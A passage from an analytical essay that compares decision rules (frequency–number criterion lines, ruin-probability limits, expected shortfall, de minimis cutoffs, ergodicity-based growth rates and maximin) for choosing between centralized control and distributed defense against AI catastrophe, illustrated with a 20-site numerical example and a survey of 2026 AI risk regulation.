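The central authority in the 20-site example would fail all of these. If ruin means extinction, a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin gives every person on Earth an extra 0.1% chance of dying that year, which is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. *Affirmative safety* (2024) summarizes an international standard for electronic safety systems that classes any failure more likely than one in 1,000 a year as "frequent". The authority's chance of ruin is exactly at that boundary. The standard uses "incredible" only for failures less likely than one in 10 million a year.

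A limit on each person's risk of death also caps the chance of extinction, since extinction kills everyone. But it wouldn't cover a bloodless coup, and it doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from a disaster, because each person's risk can be the same in both, as it was in Linnerooth-Buyer's three cases.

#### Frequency–number curves

To limit large accidents separately, regulators in several European countries use a *frequency–number curve*, or FN curve. For every number N, it shows how often accidents kill N or more people. The regulator draws a *criterion line* on the same graph, and a plant is tolerable if its curve never rises above the line. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. The usual formula for the line is

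C(N) = L / N^α

where L is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and −α is the slope of the line on the graph. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill 100 or more may happen a tenth as often as accidents that kill 10 or more. With a slope of −2, they may happen only a hundredth as often. Rheinberger and Treich interpret any slope steeper than −1 as catastrophe aversion.

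The slope works much like the aversion exponent γ. Suppose we plot points of harm instead of deaths in the 20-site example. The authority causes one accident of 100 points every thousand years, while the sites cause two accidents of 0.1 point every year. The line must then have a height of at least 0.001 × 100^α for the authority to stay within the limit, and at least 2 × 0.1^α for the sites to do so. These are the same formulas as for γ, so distributed defense does better if the line is steeper than about −1.1.

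Steep slopes put an extreme value on preventing large accidents. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the risk consultant Niels Peter Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death in an accident that kills one person. A slope of −2 implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as a loss of 7 trillion francs. A slope of −3 raises this to 7,000 trillion, although the world produces less than 100 trillion a year. If large accidents do extra damage, such as the collapse of local services, Høj recommends estimating that damage directly instead of choosing a steeper line.

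### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander used two imaginary systems to argue that criterion lines are inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Høj, 2023) describes their example. The line is C(N) = 1/N, and a system's score is the largest ratio of its frequency to the line. A score of 1 is just tolerable, and anything higher is intolerable.

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
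- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100 people. Its score is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

If we treat the two systems as one, the combined system gets twice the allowance of a single system, so the line becomes 2/N. Accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, which gives 0.11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.55. Those that kill 100 or more happen 0.01 times a year, for 0.01 × 100 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The combined score is the larger of the two, 0.55.

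Nothing about the systems has changed, so two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together, with a score of 1. Instead the combination seems to be well within the limit. A company that owned both could let every accident happen 80% more often and still pass. If the regulator judged the combination by the original line, without doubling it, the score would be 1.1 and both systems would have to close.

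Expected deaths don't have this problem. Each system kills one person a year on average, and together they kill two. The line fails because it uses only each system's highest score across all accident sizes, and these two systems reach their highest scores at different sizes.

Evans and Verlander also objected that judging a system only by its highest score ignores everything else about it. Høj illustrates this with two systems that both just meet a line with L = 0.01. One has accidents of a single size and averages 0.01 deaths a year. The other has accidents of many sizes, and its curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths. It averages 0.075 deaths a year, but both systems count as equally tolerable under the line.

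#### Replies

A regulator could reply that the inconsistency only appears when someone regroups the systems. If the law defines each plant as one system, nobody can combine two plants to get a better score. This works reasonably well for a chemical plant with a fence around it, but less well for AI, where the system could be a model, a company or a country.

Another reply is that a limit on ruin alone avoids the inconsistency. It concerns only one size of loss, so no one has to pick the highest of several scores. Two projects that each have a 0.01% chance of causing ruin have a combined chance of almost exactly 0.02%, so together they just meet a limit twice as high. But this strengthens the objection about ignoring everything else, because the limit ignores every loss short of ruin.

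Evans and Verlander's own proposal, minimizing expected disutility, also has difficulties. It needs a probability for every size of accident, which they approximate from recorded frequencies. Rheinberger and Treich mention Bedford's criticism that this is a mistake for rare events, because too few have occurred to estimate their probabilities this way.

### A limit as a check on optimistic averages

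According to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators who use these limits usually start by discarding every option that breaks the limit. They then choose among the rest by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the options' average outcomes.

A limit on the probability of ruin is useful when estimates of expected value are too optimistic. Suppose a ministry is considering an AI project with a 1% yearly chance of ruin, which amounts to 1 point a year in expected harm. Supporters estimate its benefits at 3 points a year, so the project looks worthwhile on average. If the real benefits are only half a point, going ahead is a mistake, and nobody can correct it after ruin. A limit of 0.01% a year would block the project however large the promised benefits were. The drawback is that it would also block the project if the benefits were real.

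A limit does not protect against underestimates of the probability of ruin. Supporters who exaggerate the benefits may also underestimate this risk, and the limit gives them a reason to produce an estimate just below it. The ministry could ask for an upper bound instead of a best estimate, but no AI authority has a record long enough to justify a bound as low as 0.01%.

Rheinberger and Treich mainly object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A limit of 0.01% rejects an arrangement with a 0.0101% chance of ruin and accepts one with a 0.0099% chance, though the two are almost equally dangerous. Such a limit also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because no benefit can make up for exceeding it. A defender can answer that speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still save lives. That is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't help in choosing the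 number.

### What the probability of ruin leaves out

Ranking arrangements only by their chance of ruin, instead of using that chance as a filter, would be a poor rule because it ignores bounded harm, however large.

In the 20-site example, suppose each site has a 50% chance of a breach every year, and each breach does 4 points of harm instead of 0.1. The expected harm of distributed defense is then 40 points a year, 400 times that of centralized control. But even if every site fails, 20 of the 100 points remain and the sites recover, so the chance of ruin is still zero and distributed defense still ranks first. Similarly, an arrangement would not rank lower for losing 15% of the world's population every few decades, as long as civilization recovered each time.

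The rule also gives too much weight to tiny differences. Someone following it would accept an extra 40 points of harm every year to reduce the yearly chance of ruin from 0.1% to 0.0999%. Bostrom's advice to maximize the chance of an OK outcome would have the same result if people applied it strictly, but he offers it as a rule of thumb.

#### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years, and is a compromise between the overall average and the chance of ruin. Under the central authority, one in 1,000 equally likely years ends in ruin, a loss of 100 points. The worst 1% are that year and nine years with no loss, so the expected shortfall is 10 points. Under distributed defense, the worst 1% are years with six or more breaches, and the expected shortfall is 0.63 points.

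| Share of years included | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
| All years (expected harm) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Worst 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Worst 27% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Worst 5% | 2 | 0.51 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 0.63 |
| Worst 0.1% | 100 | 0.75 |

Centralized control does better than distributed defense if the analyst averages over more than about the worst 27% of years, and worse if the analyst averages over fewer.

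Unlike the probability of ruin, expected shortfall includes bounded harm. If each breach did 4 points of harm and each site still had the original 10% chance of a breach, distributed defense would average about 25 points of harm in the worst 1% of years, and centralized control would look safer again.

Expected shortfall is also better than *value at risk*, a measure that banks have long used. Value at risk is the loss that a bank has only a small probability of exceeding, such as 1%. At the 1% level, the central authority's value at risk is zero, because there is no loss in 99.9% of years. A bank could hide a ruinous risk from this measure by making it rare enough.

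Expected shortfall can also miss differences in the probability of ruin. In the worst 0.1% of years, an authority with a 0.1% chance of failure and one with a 1% chance both have a shortfall of 100 points. The analyst therefore has to choose a share of worst years larger than the probabilities being compared, and still decide how many points ruin is worth. The measure also doesn't fully answer Evans and Verlander, because if two systems each just meet a limit on expected shortfall, their combined shortfall can be less than the sum of the two limits, though never more.

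### When is a risk small enough to ignore?

Besides a limit above which a risk is too large, regulators need a cutoff below which it is too small to bother with, or *de minimis*. Adler lists some American cutoffs. The Environmental Protection Agency considers stricter rules for a cancer-causing air pollutant if it adds more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The Food and Drug Administration uses the same figure for some food additives, but applies it to a person who eats more of the additive than 90% of consumers do. For workplace chemicals, the cutoff is closer to one in a thousand.

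These cutoffs are for the risk to one person, and using them for extinction would be a serious mistake. Ignoring a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people means ignoring 8,000 expected deaths a year, even before counting future generations.

A cutoff is appealing because it avoids fanaticism. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real and billions of people would die, the expected loss is several lives. That is surely worse than losing a wallet, so maximizing expected utility means handing it over. A decision rule with a cutoff avoids this result by removing every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculating expected utility.

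But many negligible risks can add up to a serious one, which Smith calls the disjunction problem. The central authority has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, which is too high to neglect. Its chance of failing in any given hour is about one in nine million. An official who ignored every hourly risk below one in a million would therefore ignore this one every hour for a century, despite a 9.5% chance of ruin over that time. Dividing the risk by cause has the same effect, since an analyst can describe a thousand different thefts, each too unlikely to count.

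Smith's solution is to measure *normic* risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, given the evidence, rather than on its probability. Adler is more skeptical of cutoffs in general. He argues that an ideal decision-maker would have no reason to ignore any probability. Real officials have limited time, so a cutoff may be a sensible shortcut, but nobody has a good method for telling which cutoffs are justified. For ruin, the safest use of a cutoff is probably to decide which risks to study first, after adding up the total probability from all causes over a long period.

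### Limits for AI in 2026

Governments and companies have so far adopted AI rules that mostly limit what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A typical threshold is whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which does not specify how much help is meaningful or how likely an attack is.

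The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. To judge this, they must normally define measurable tiers of risk in terms of the model's capabilities and add a safety margin. They may also use risk estimates to define the tiers. The code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it does not set a maximum probability. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the estimates can be in words instead of numbers.

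California's law SB 53 is more exact about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it sets no maximum probability for such an event, so it provides only the severity part of a limit.

Company frameworks have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies higher if they state the risk they will tolerate at least partly as a probability. One framework scored zero because it referred only to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI to accept, which lets developers use safety engineering terms without a standard that anyone can check.

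Researchers have proposed ways to add the missing probabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends setting lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme risks, as aviation does. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that links capabilities, attackers and defenses in a network of conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that a system will cause more than a given amount of harm. A high enough chance could trigger an audit or a pause. Any strict limit would be hard to meet at present, because the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for most of the risks they considered.

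None of these rules limits the total risk from a whole arrangement. The EU code asks developers about "overall systemic risk", but this means the combined risks of one model, not the risks of all models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many developers look only at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the risk from competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but after fifty such increases the risk is more than eleven times as high.

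Limits on individual models or developers also distort the comparison between centralized control and distributed defense. If regulators allow each developer a 0.01% yearly chance of causing ruin, twenty independent developers who just meet this limit all pass, although their combined chance is about 0.2%. A central authority with a 0.1% chance fails, although it is half as likely to cause ruin as the twenty developers combined. To treat the two arrangements equally, regulators would have to set one limit for the whole country or world. A central authority could then have the whole limit, while each of the twenty developers would get a twentieth of it.

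## Averaging over time instead of over possibilities: the ergodicity argument

Expected harm, the penalties for spread and the probability of ruin are all calculated over many possible futures, although only one will happen. The physicist Ole Peters argues that a decision-maker should instead ask how a single future unfolds over a long time, which can give the opposite answer to an average over possible futures. In the 20-site example, his rule makes centralized control either better than distributed defense or infinitely worse, depending on how much is left when the central authority fails.

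### A good bet that loses money

Peters's standard example is a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long history heads and tails come up about equally often, so the player loses about 10% every two rounds, or 5% a round.

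Both figures are correct. If many people start with $100 and play two rounds, a quarter end with $225, half with $90 and a quarter with $36. The average is $110.25, but three-quarters of the players have lost money.

| Rounds | Average over all players | Typical (median) player | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $10²³ | almost nothing | 0.01% |

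The average keeps rising because a shrinking number of lucky players become unimaginably rich.

A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. More exactly, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, require its expected value to stay constant over time and its average over a single history to converge to that value with probability one. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic by this definition.

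#### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose a player starts with wealth W₀ and the coin multiplies it by r₁ in the first round, r₂ in the second, and so on. After T rounds the player has

W = W₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the average growth per round:

ln(W / W₀) ÷ T = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T) ÷ T

The right-hand side is an average of independent random numbers, so over a long history it approaches its expected value. For the coin, that is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) ÷ 2 = −0.053. Taking the exponential gives a factor of 0.949 a round, which is the 5% loss. We can therefore find the long-run growth rate of anything that multiplies by averaging the logarithm of its growth factor.

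The logarithm is the right measure only when each round multiplies the player's wealth. If heads always paid $50 and tails always cost $40, whatever the player's wealth, gains and losses would add instead, and the player's average gain per round over a long history would approach the ordinary average of $5.

The calculation also shows how much to bet. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, instead of all of it, gains about 0.6% a round in the long run, the highest possible rate. Staking half just breaks even. This rule of choosing the stake with the highest long-run growth is the Kelly criterion, published in 1956. Agents trained to maximize expected reward can fail to find that stake. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained with a standard algorithm on a version of this game lost money, though less than a player who stakes everything.

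### Why a civilization might care about the time average

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) accuses economists of assuming ergodicity everywhere without checking. According to Peters and Gell-Mann, an expected value matters to a decision-maker only when a large group shares its gains and losses or when the quantity is ergodic. Otherwise, the average includes histories that the decision-maker will never experience. They propose that a rational person should maximize the time-average growth of wealth instead.

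This argument seems to apply even better to a civilization than to a gambler, because gamblers can pool their losses but humanity has no other civilizations to share its losses with. Humanity's losses also compound, since a war or an epidemic destroys part of what earlier generations built and leaves less to build on.

The forum essay *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* applies the argument to a game that the economist Tyler Cowen put to the philosopher William MacAskill. Pressing a button has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Each press multiplies expected happiness by 1.8, so someone who maximizes expected happiness should keep pressing. But in a simulation of 500 worlds, the last surviving world ended after 59 rounds. The chance that a world survives 200 rounds is about one in 1.4 billion.

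The result can change if several people play the coin game separately and divide their total wealth equally after every round, which matters for distributed defense.

| Players who share | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 20 | +4.5% |

With twenty players, one person's bad luck barely affects the group, and everyone gets close to the 5% average gain. Hospitals that take in each other's patients after a breach benefit in a similar way. But if all twenty players' results depend on the same coin flip, sharing doesn't help and they lose 5% a round again. One commenter on the essay compares this to biology, where chance can wipe out a small population but rarely a large one. The commenter suggests that a world in which everyone makes the same bet is as fragile as a small population.

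### The time average in the 20-site example

To apply the rule, suppose each breach at a site destroys 0.1% of whatever value exists at the time, instead of a fixed 0.1 point. Distributed defense has two breaches a year on average, so its effect on yearly log growth is

2 × ln(0.999) = −0.0020

If the central authority fails, a share s of the value remains. Centralized control therefore changes yearly log growth by 0.001 × ln(s).

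| Share left after the authority fails | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0007 | −0.0020 |
| 13.5% | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |
| 1% | −0.0046 | −0.0020 |
| One billionth | −0.0207 | −0.0020 |
| Nothing | −∞ | −0.0020 |

Centralized control does better than distributed defense if its failure leaves more than about 13.5% of value. It does about ten times worse if failure leaves a billionth, and infinitely worse if failure leaves nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on whether "total loss" means exactly total. If a world without humans would still have a tiny amount of value because animals would live on, centralized control gets a finite score, but if that world would have no value, the score is minus infinity. Under expected harm, this difference would hardly matter.

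The rule also can't compare two arrangements that could both end in ruin, because both score minus infinity. Distributed defense with even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing everything would score no better than a central authority with a 0.1% chance. An analyst would have to go back to comparing the probabilities of ruin.

The finite rows assume that civilization recovers its normal growth after the authority fails. A permanent dictatorship might preserve half of existing value but stop all further progress. If value would otherwise grow by 2% a year, distributed defense reduces that to about 1.8%. Under centralized control, growth would eventually stop for good, so its long-run rate would be zero. Distributed defense would then have the higher long-run growth rate, even though the dictatorship preserved far more than 13.5% of existing value.

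The result also depends on the assumption that each breach destroys a fixed share of value. If each one instead destroyed a fixed 0.1 point while the economy grew, the losses would shrink to a negligible share of the economy, and centralized control would do worse whenever its failure destroyed any fixed share. The essay on longtermism uses growth rates for repeated, multiplicative bets and expected value for other bets. The commenter who made the comparison with biology also asked how anyone could tell which kind of bet the world faces, and for AI there is no good evidence either way.

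#### How long is the long run?

The time average describes what almost certainly happens over a long enough history, which in the 20-site example means several centuries. If ruin leaves nothing, centralized control stays ahead for as long as the authority survives, except in rare periods without breaches. The authority has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, and distributed defense becomes more likely to be ahead only after 693 years. By then, assuming no other growth, repeated breaches would have reduced a typical distributed world to a quarter of its original value.

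A government planning for the next hundred years could therefore accept everything Peters says about long histories and still find that centralized control will probably leave it better off. It might reject centralized control because of the 9.5% chance of ruin, but it would then be basing its decision on a possible future that will probably not happen, which is what Peters wanted to avoid.

### The Copenhagen experiments

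Peters's theory also predicts how people behave. Someone who wants wealth to grow quickly should be indifferent to risk when gains and losses are added to wealth, and should act as if utility were logarithmic when they multiply it. The theory therefore predicts that η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Peters contrasts this with the usual assumption that each person has a stable attitude to risk.

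Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in Copenhagen. On each of two days, 18 participants received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and saw a series of abstract images, each of which changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, up to 428 kroner, and on the other each multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly one-half to two. Participants then made 312 choices a day in a brain scanner between pairs of gambles, each offering an even chance of either of two images. They did not see the results during the task, and at the end the experimenters applied ten randomly selected outcomes to each participant's money.

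Meder and colleagues estimated η at about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, both close to the predictions. When a logarithmic player and a risk-neutral player would choose differently, participants took the logarithmic option 49% of the time on the additive day and 72% on the multiplicative day. Every participant came closer to Peters's prediction than to a constant η across both days.

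Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) raise the main objection in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They argue that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one and the participant received its result immediately. Participants received only a final payment, which depended on ten outcomes together, so expected utility theory should apply to that payment rather than to each round. They add that multiplied outcomes are harder to predict than added ones. Because people tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear, participants could have been more cautious on the multiplicative day without caring about long-run growth.

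Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a larger experiment to answer such criticisms. They registered their analysis in advance and showed 58 participants their wealth throughout, updating it after every choice. The estimates of η were 0.10 when outcomes added and 1.06 when they multiplied, and every participant was more cautious when outcomes multiplied. Personality still mattered, since people who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be so in the other.

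This is strong evidence that people adjust to the way gains and losses accumulate. It is weaker evidence against expected utility theory, because Skjold and colleagues tested what they call a specific interpretation of that theory, in which the same η applies to wealth in every round. Participants, however, were paid only according to their final wealth. The experiment also provides little evidence about ruin, because the experimenters kept wealth within a range where choices would be informative. Even a perfect description of how people gamble would not establish how much risk of extinction a government should accept.

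### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Doctor and colleagues reject Peters's main accusation. The axioms of expected utility apply even to a single choice, so the theory does not need to assume long histories or parallel worlds. Using an average to rank options also does not imply that anyone will experience that average.

They also argue that growth rates can give terrible advice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

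- Process A multiplies wealth by 1/1,000 every round, with certainty. The person ends up with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% each round. Otherwise it multiplies wealth by 10^(−200,000), which leaves practically nothing. The person has a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million.

In powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 a round and B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. The growth rule therefore ranks A above B, even though A is certain to lead to poverty and B is almost certain to lead to wealth.

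The disaster would almost certainly happen if B continued for 100,000 rounds, so a defender of the rule can say that three rounds are not a long run. The defender then needs a way to decide when a history is long enough, and the 20-site example has the same difficulty. B also resembles centralized control, because an enormous penalty on a very unlikely outcome determines the ranking in both cases.

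Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that their method offers little insight into one-time gambles, such as a coin toss after which the player will die. They consider these gambles unusual because most gambles affect what a person can do next. That effect on later choices is a good reason to take ruin seriously, but a choice that could end all later choices is hard to treat as one round in an endless series.

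#### Peters's reply

Peters and Hulme restated the case against expected utility in 2025, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. They imagine an investor who can borrow without interest to buy an asset with a 5% average return and 20% volatility. The investor's wealth grows fastest if they hold 1.25 times their wealth in the asset. An investor who maximizes expected utility instead holds 1.25 ÷ η times their wealth, where η measures their risk aversion. At η = 0.4 they hold about three times their wealth, and that wealth shrinks by about 4% a year in the long run. Their utility falls too, because it always rises and falls with wealth.

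Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, make the same criticism but also connect the two theories. For many kinds of growth, they find a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. Maximizing the expected value of that function is the same as maximizing long-run growth, so the two theories recommend the same choices if it is also the person's utility function. They see this as an advantage because circumstances determine the function, and nobody has to guess it from a person's character.

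The investor with η = 0.4 has not necessarily made a mistake, though. Such a person knows that most long histories end badly and accepts this for a small chance of enormous wealth. Peters and Hulme show that expected-utility maximizers can end up with less utility in almost every long history, but this doesn't show that they chose badly by their own standards. Most people who find the coin game unattractive don't share those standards. The economist Roger Farmer points out in *The Peters Paradox* that someone with logarithmic utility would also refuse Peters's bets.

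#### Samuelson's older objection

Economists had a similar dispute about investment decades earlier. Some writers hoped that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth would be right for every long-term investor, whatever their utility function. Paul Samuelson objected that it is right only for investors with logarithmic utility. A more cautious investor should take less risk even over a very long period, because the rare histories that end badly still count.

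Samuelson also proved that the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can go around in circles. Suppose one of three equally likely threats will appear, and three plans leave these amounts of value:

| | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Threat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A has a two-thirds chance of beating B, B has a two-thirds chance of beating C, and C has a two-thirds chance of beating A. Growth rates can't form a cycle like this, because each option's growth rate is a single number. But over a finite period, we can't justify choosing an option just by showing that it will probably finish ahead.

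#### Is it science?

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes the harshest attack, arguing that Peters's approach has produced few falsifiable predictions. He accepts that it makes one about how much people should invest in shares, but complains that it offers no answer to ordinary questions such as how much to save and spend in youth, middle age and retirement. The label "pseudoscience" looks too strong after the second Copenhagen experiment, which tested falsifiable numerical predictions made in advance. The complaint about saving and spending is harder to dismiss, because a government choosing how to control AI also cares about what happens before the long run, including how many people suffer.

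In a separate exchange, Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, and John Kay argued that ergodicity economics works only where no real uncertainty remains, and that in those cases it restates a version of expected utility theory. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), Hulme, Peters and nine colleagues answered that uncertainty is large in the cases they study, and that experiments show that the two theories make different predictions. Ford and Kay maintained in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that their criticism remained unanswered.

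Ford raised a simpler problem in a comment on the longtermism essay. Two rounds of Peters's coin are equivalent to a single bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. If we should use expected value for single bets and growth rates for repeated ones, the same gamble is good or bad depending on how we describe it. Ford also warned that treating ruin as a special case could oblige humanity to drop everything else and prepare for asteroid strikes.

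Others now defend the theory by giving up independence, one of the axioms of expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that rational people can reject this axiom, and that Peters's approach offers a principled replacement. The growth rule does sometimes differ from logarithmic utility. Suppose someone with $100 can repeatedly bet on a fair coin, winning $60 or losing $50 each time. Because these amounts are fixed, the growth rule uses the average gain of $5 per toss, so someone following it accepts. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the first toss, because for them an even chance of having $160 or $50 is worse than keeping $100. Refusing seems wiser here, since two losses in a row would leave nothing to bet.

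### Expressing the warning as expected utility

The ergodicity argument's warning about averaging losses that multiply still holds despite these objections. An official who approves one risky project after another because each has a good average can be almost certain to end up with very little. Expected utility can account for this if the official evaluates what is left at the end of the whole series and uses a utility function that gives enough weight to severe losses.

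It can also express different degrees of caution. In the 20-site example, the share of value that must survive the central authority's failure for centralized control to come out ahead over a year depends on η:

| η | Share that must be left |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 13.5% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 45% |

Peters's argument supports using the second row, because losses in this version of the example multiply. A government more worried about a near-total loss can choose a lower row, but it has to defend that choice as a judgment about how bad such a loss would be.

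Compounding makes little difference here. Over a century, the sites lose about 18 points on average if each breach destroys 0.1% of the remaining value, compared with 20 points if each destroys a fixed 0.1 point. The warning would matter much more if breaches were frequent and large. If each one destroyed 40% of the remaining value, as tails does in Peters's game, two breaches a year would leave a typical distributed world with less than 1% of its value after five years.

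## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown: precautionary rules

Expected harm, limits on ruin and long-run growth rates all require probabilities. For ruin from AI, the available forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, and we have no record to check them against. Precautionary rules let us choose without reliable probabilities, usually by focusing on the worst that could happen. The simplest one favors distributed defense in the 20-site example, but it gives no reason to prefer either arrangement once both can end in ruin.

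### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces *risk*, because they know the possible results and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, we know what could happen but have no basis for assigning probabilities. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. Under *ignorance*, we can't even list everything that could happen.

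Milton Friedman and other economists rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Anyone who bets at even odds on drawing a blue ball from an urn acts as if at least half the balls were blue. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, answers that we can't learn what is in the urn from such a bet. He adds that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

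Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities. Sometimes a range is enough to choose between the arrangements. If the central authority's yearly chance of ruin is between 0.01% and 0.15%, its expected harm is at most 0.15 point a year. That is less than the sites' 0.2 point, so centralized control has the lower expected harm across the whole range. But if the range is 0.01% to 1%, either arrangement could have the lower expected harm.

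An official could then assume the worst end of every range. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this pessimism, which is a response to unknown probabilities, from giving extra weight to bad outcomes whose probabilities we know. But assuming the worst penalizes whichever arrangement we know less about. Ten years of records for the sites might be consistent with a yearly breach rate of up to 15%, or 0.3 point of expected harm a year. Ten years without a failure by the authority would be consistent with a yearly failure rate of up to 26%, or 26 points. If a common cause could also bring ruin under distributed defense, ten years without one would be consistent with the same 26%, and the two arrangements would look about equally bad.

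Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a danger that nobody can quantify, and warns that ignoring it could seriously skew an analysis.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the *precautionary principle* is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad argument for delay but leaves open which measures to take. *Gain-of-Function Research* applies this version to risky experiments on disease-causing organisms. Officials could not use uncertainty as a reason to ignore the dangers, but they would not necessarily have to forbid the experiments.

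A stronger version came from about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They wanted governments to take precautions before science had fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The usual idea is that the proposer must meet some threshold of evidence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that this means proving safety with absolute certainty.

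Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about an AI model's safety. A developer who has to show that a model is safe has a reason to study it. If regulators presume the model safe until someone proves otherwise, the developer may prefer not to find out whether it is.

### Maximin

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option where you either receive $100 or get shot and one where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second option seems wiser, and it is also the maximin choice.

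As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. It prefers an option worth either 7 or 6 to one worth either 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore recommends it only under four conditions, which he based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
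- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

In the 20-site example, the worst possible loss in any one year is 100 points under centralized control and 2 points under distributed defense, which occurs if all twenty sites fail. Maximin therefore favors distributed defense, and would still favor it if the authority's chance of failure fell from 0.1% to one in a billion.

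Over a century, the answer reverses. If every site failed every year, the losses would total 200 points, twice the cost of ruin. The chance of this is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so Gardiner would surely dismiss it as unrealistic. But if the sites fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail in a single year is only one in 10²⁰, which also seems unrealistic. An official who wants to discard unrealistic outcomes therefore still has to judge probabilities.

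If a common cause could destroy everything, both arrangements would have a worst case of 100 points, and maximin would rank them equally. It would do so whether the chance of such a cause was 1% or much smaller, as long as the cause counted as realistic.

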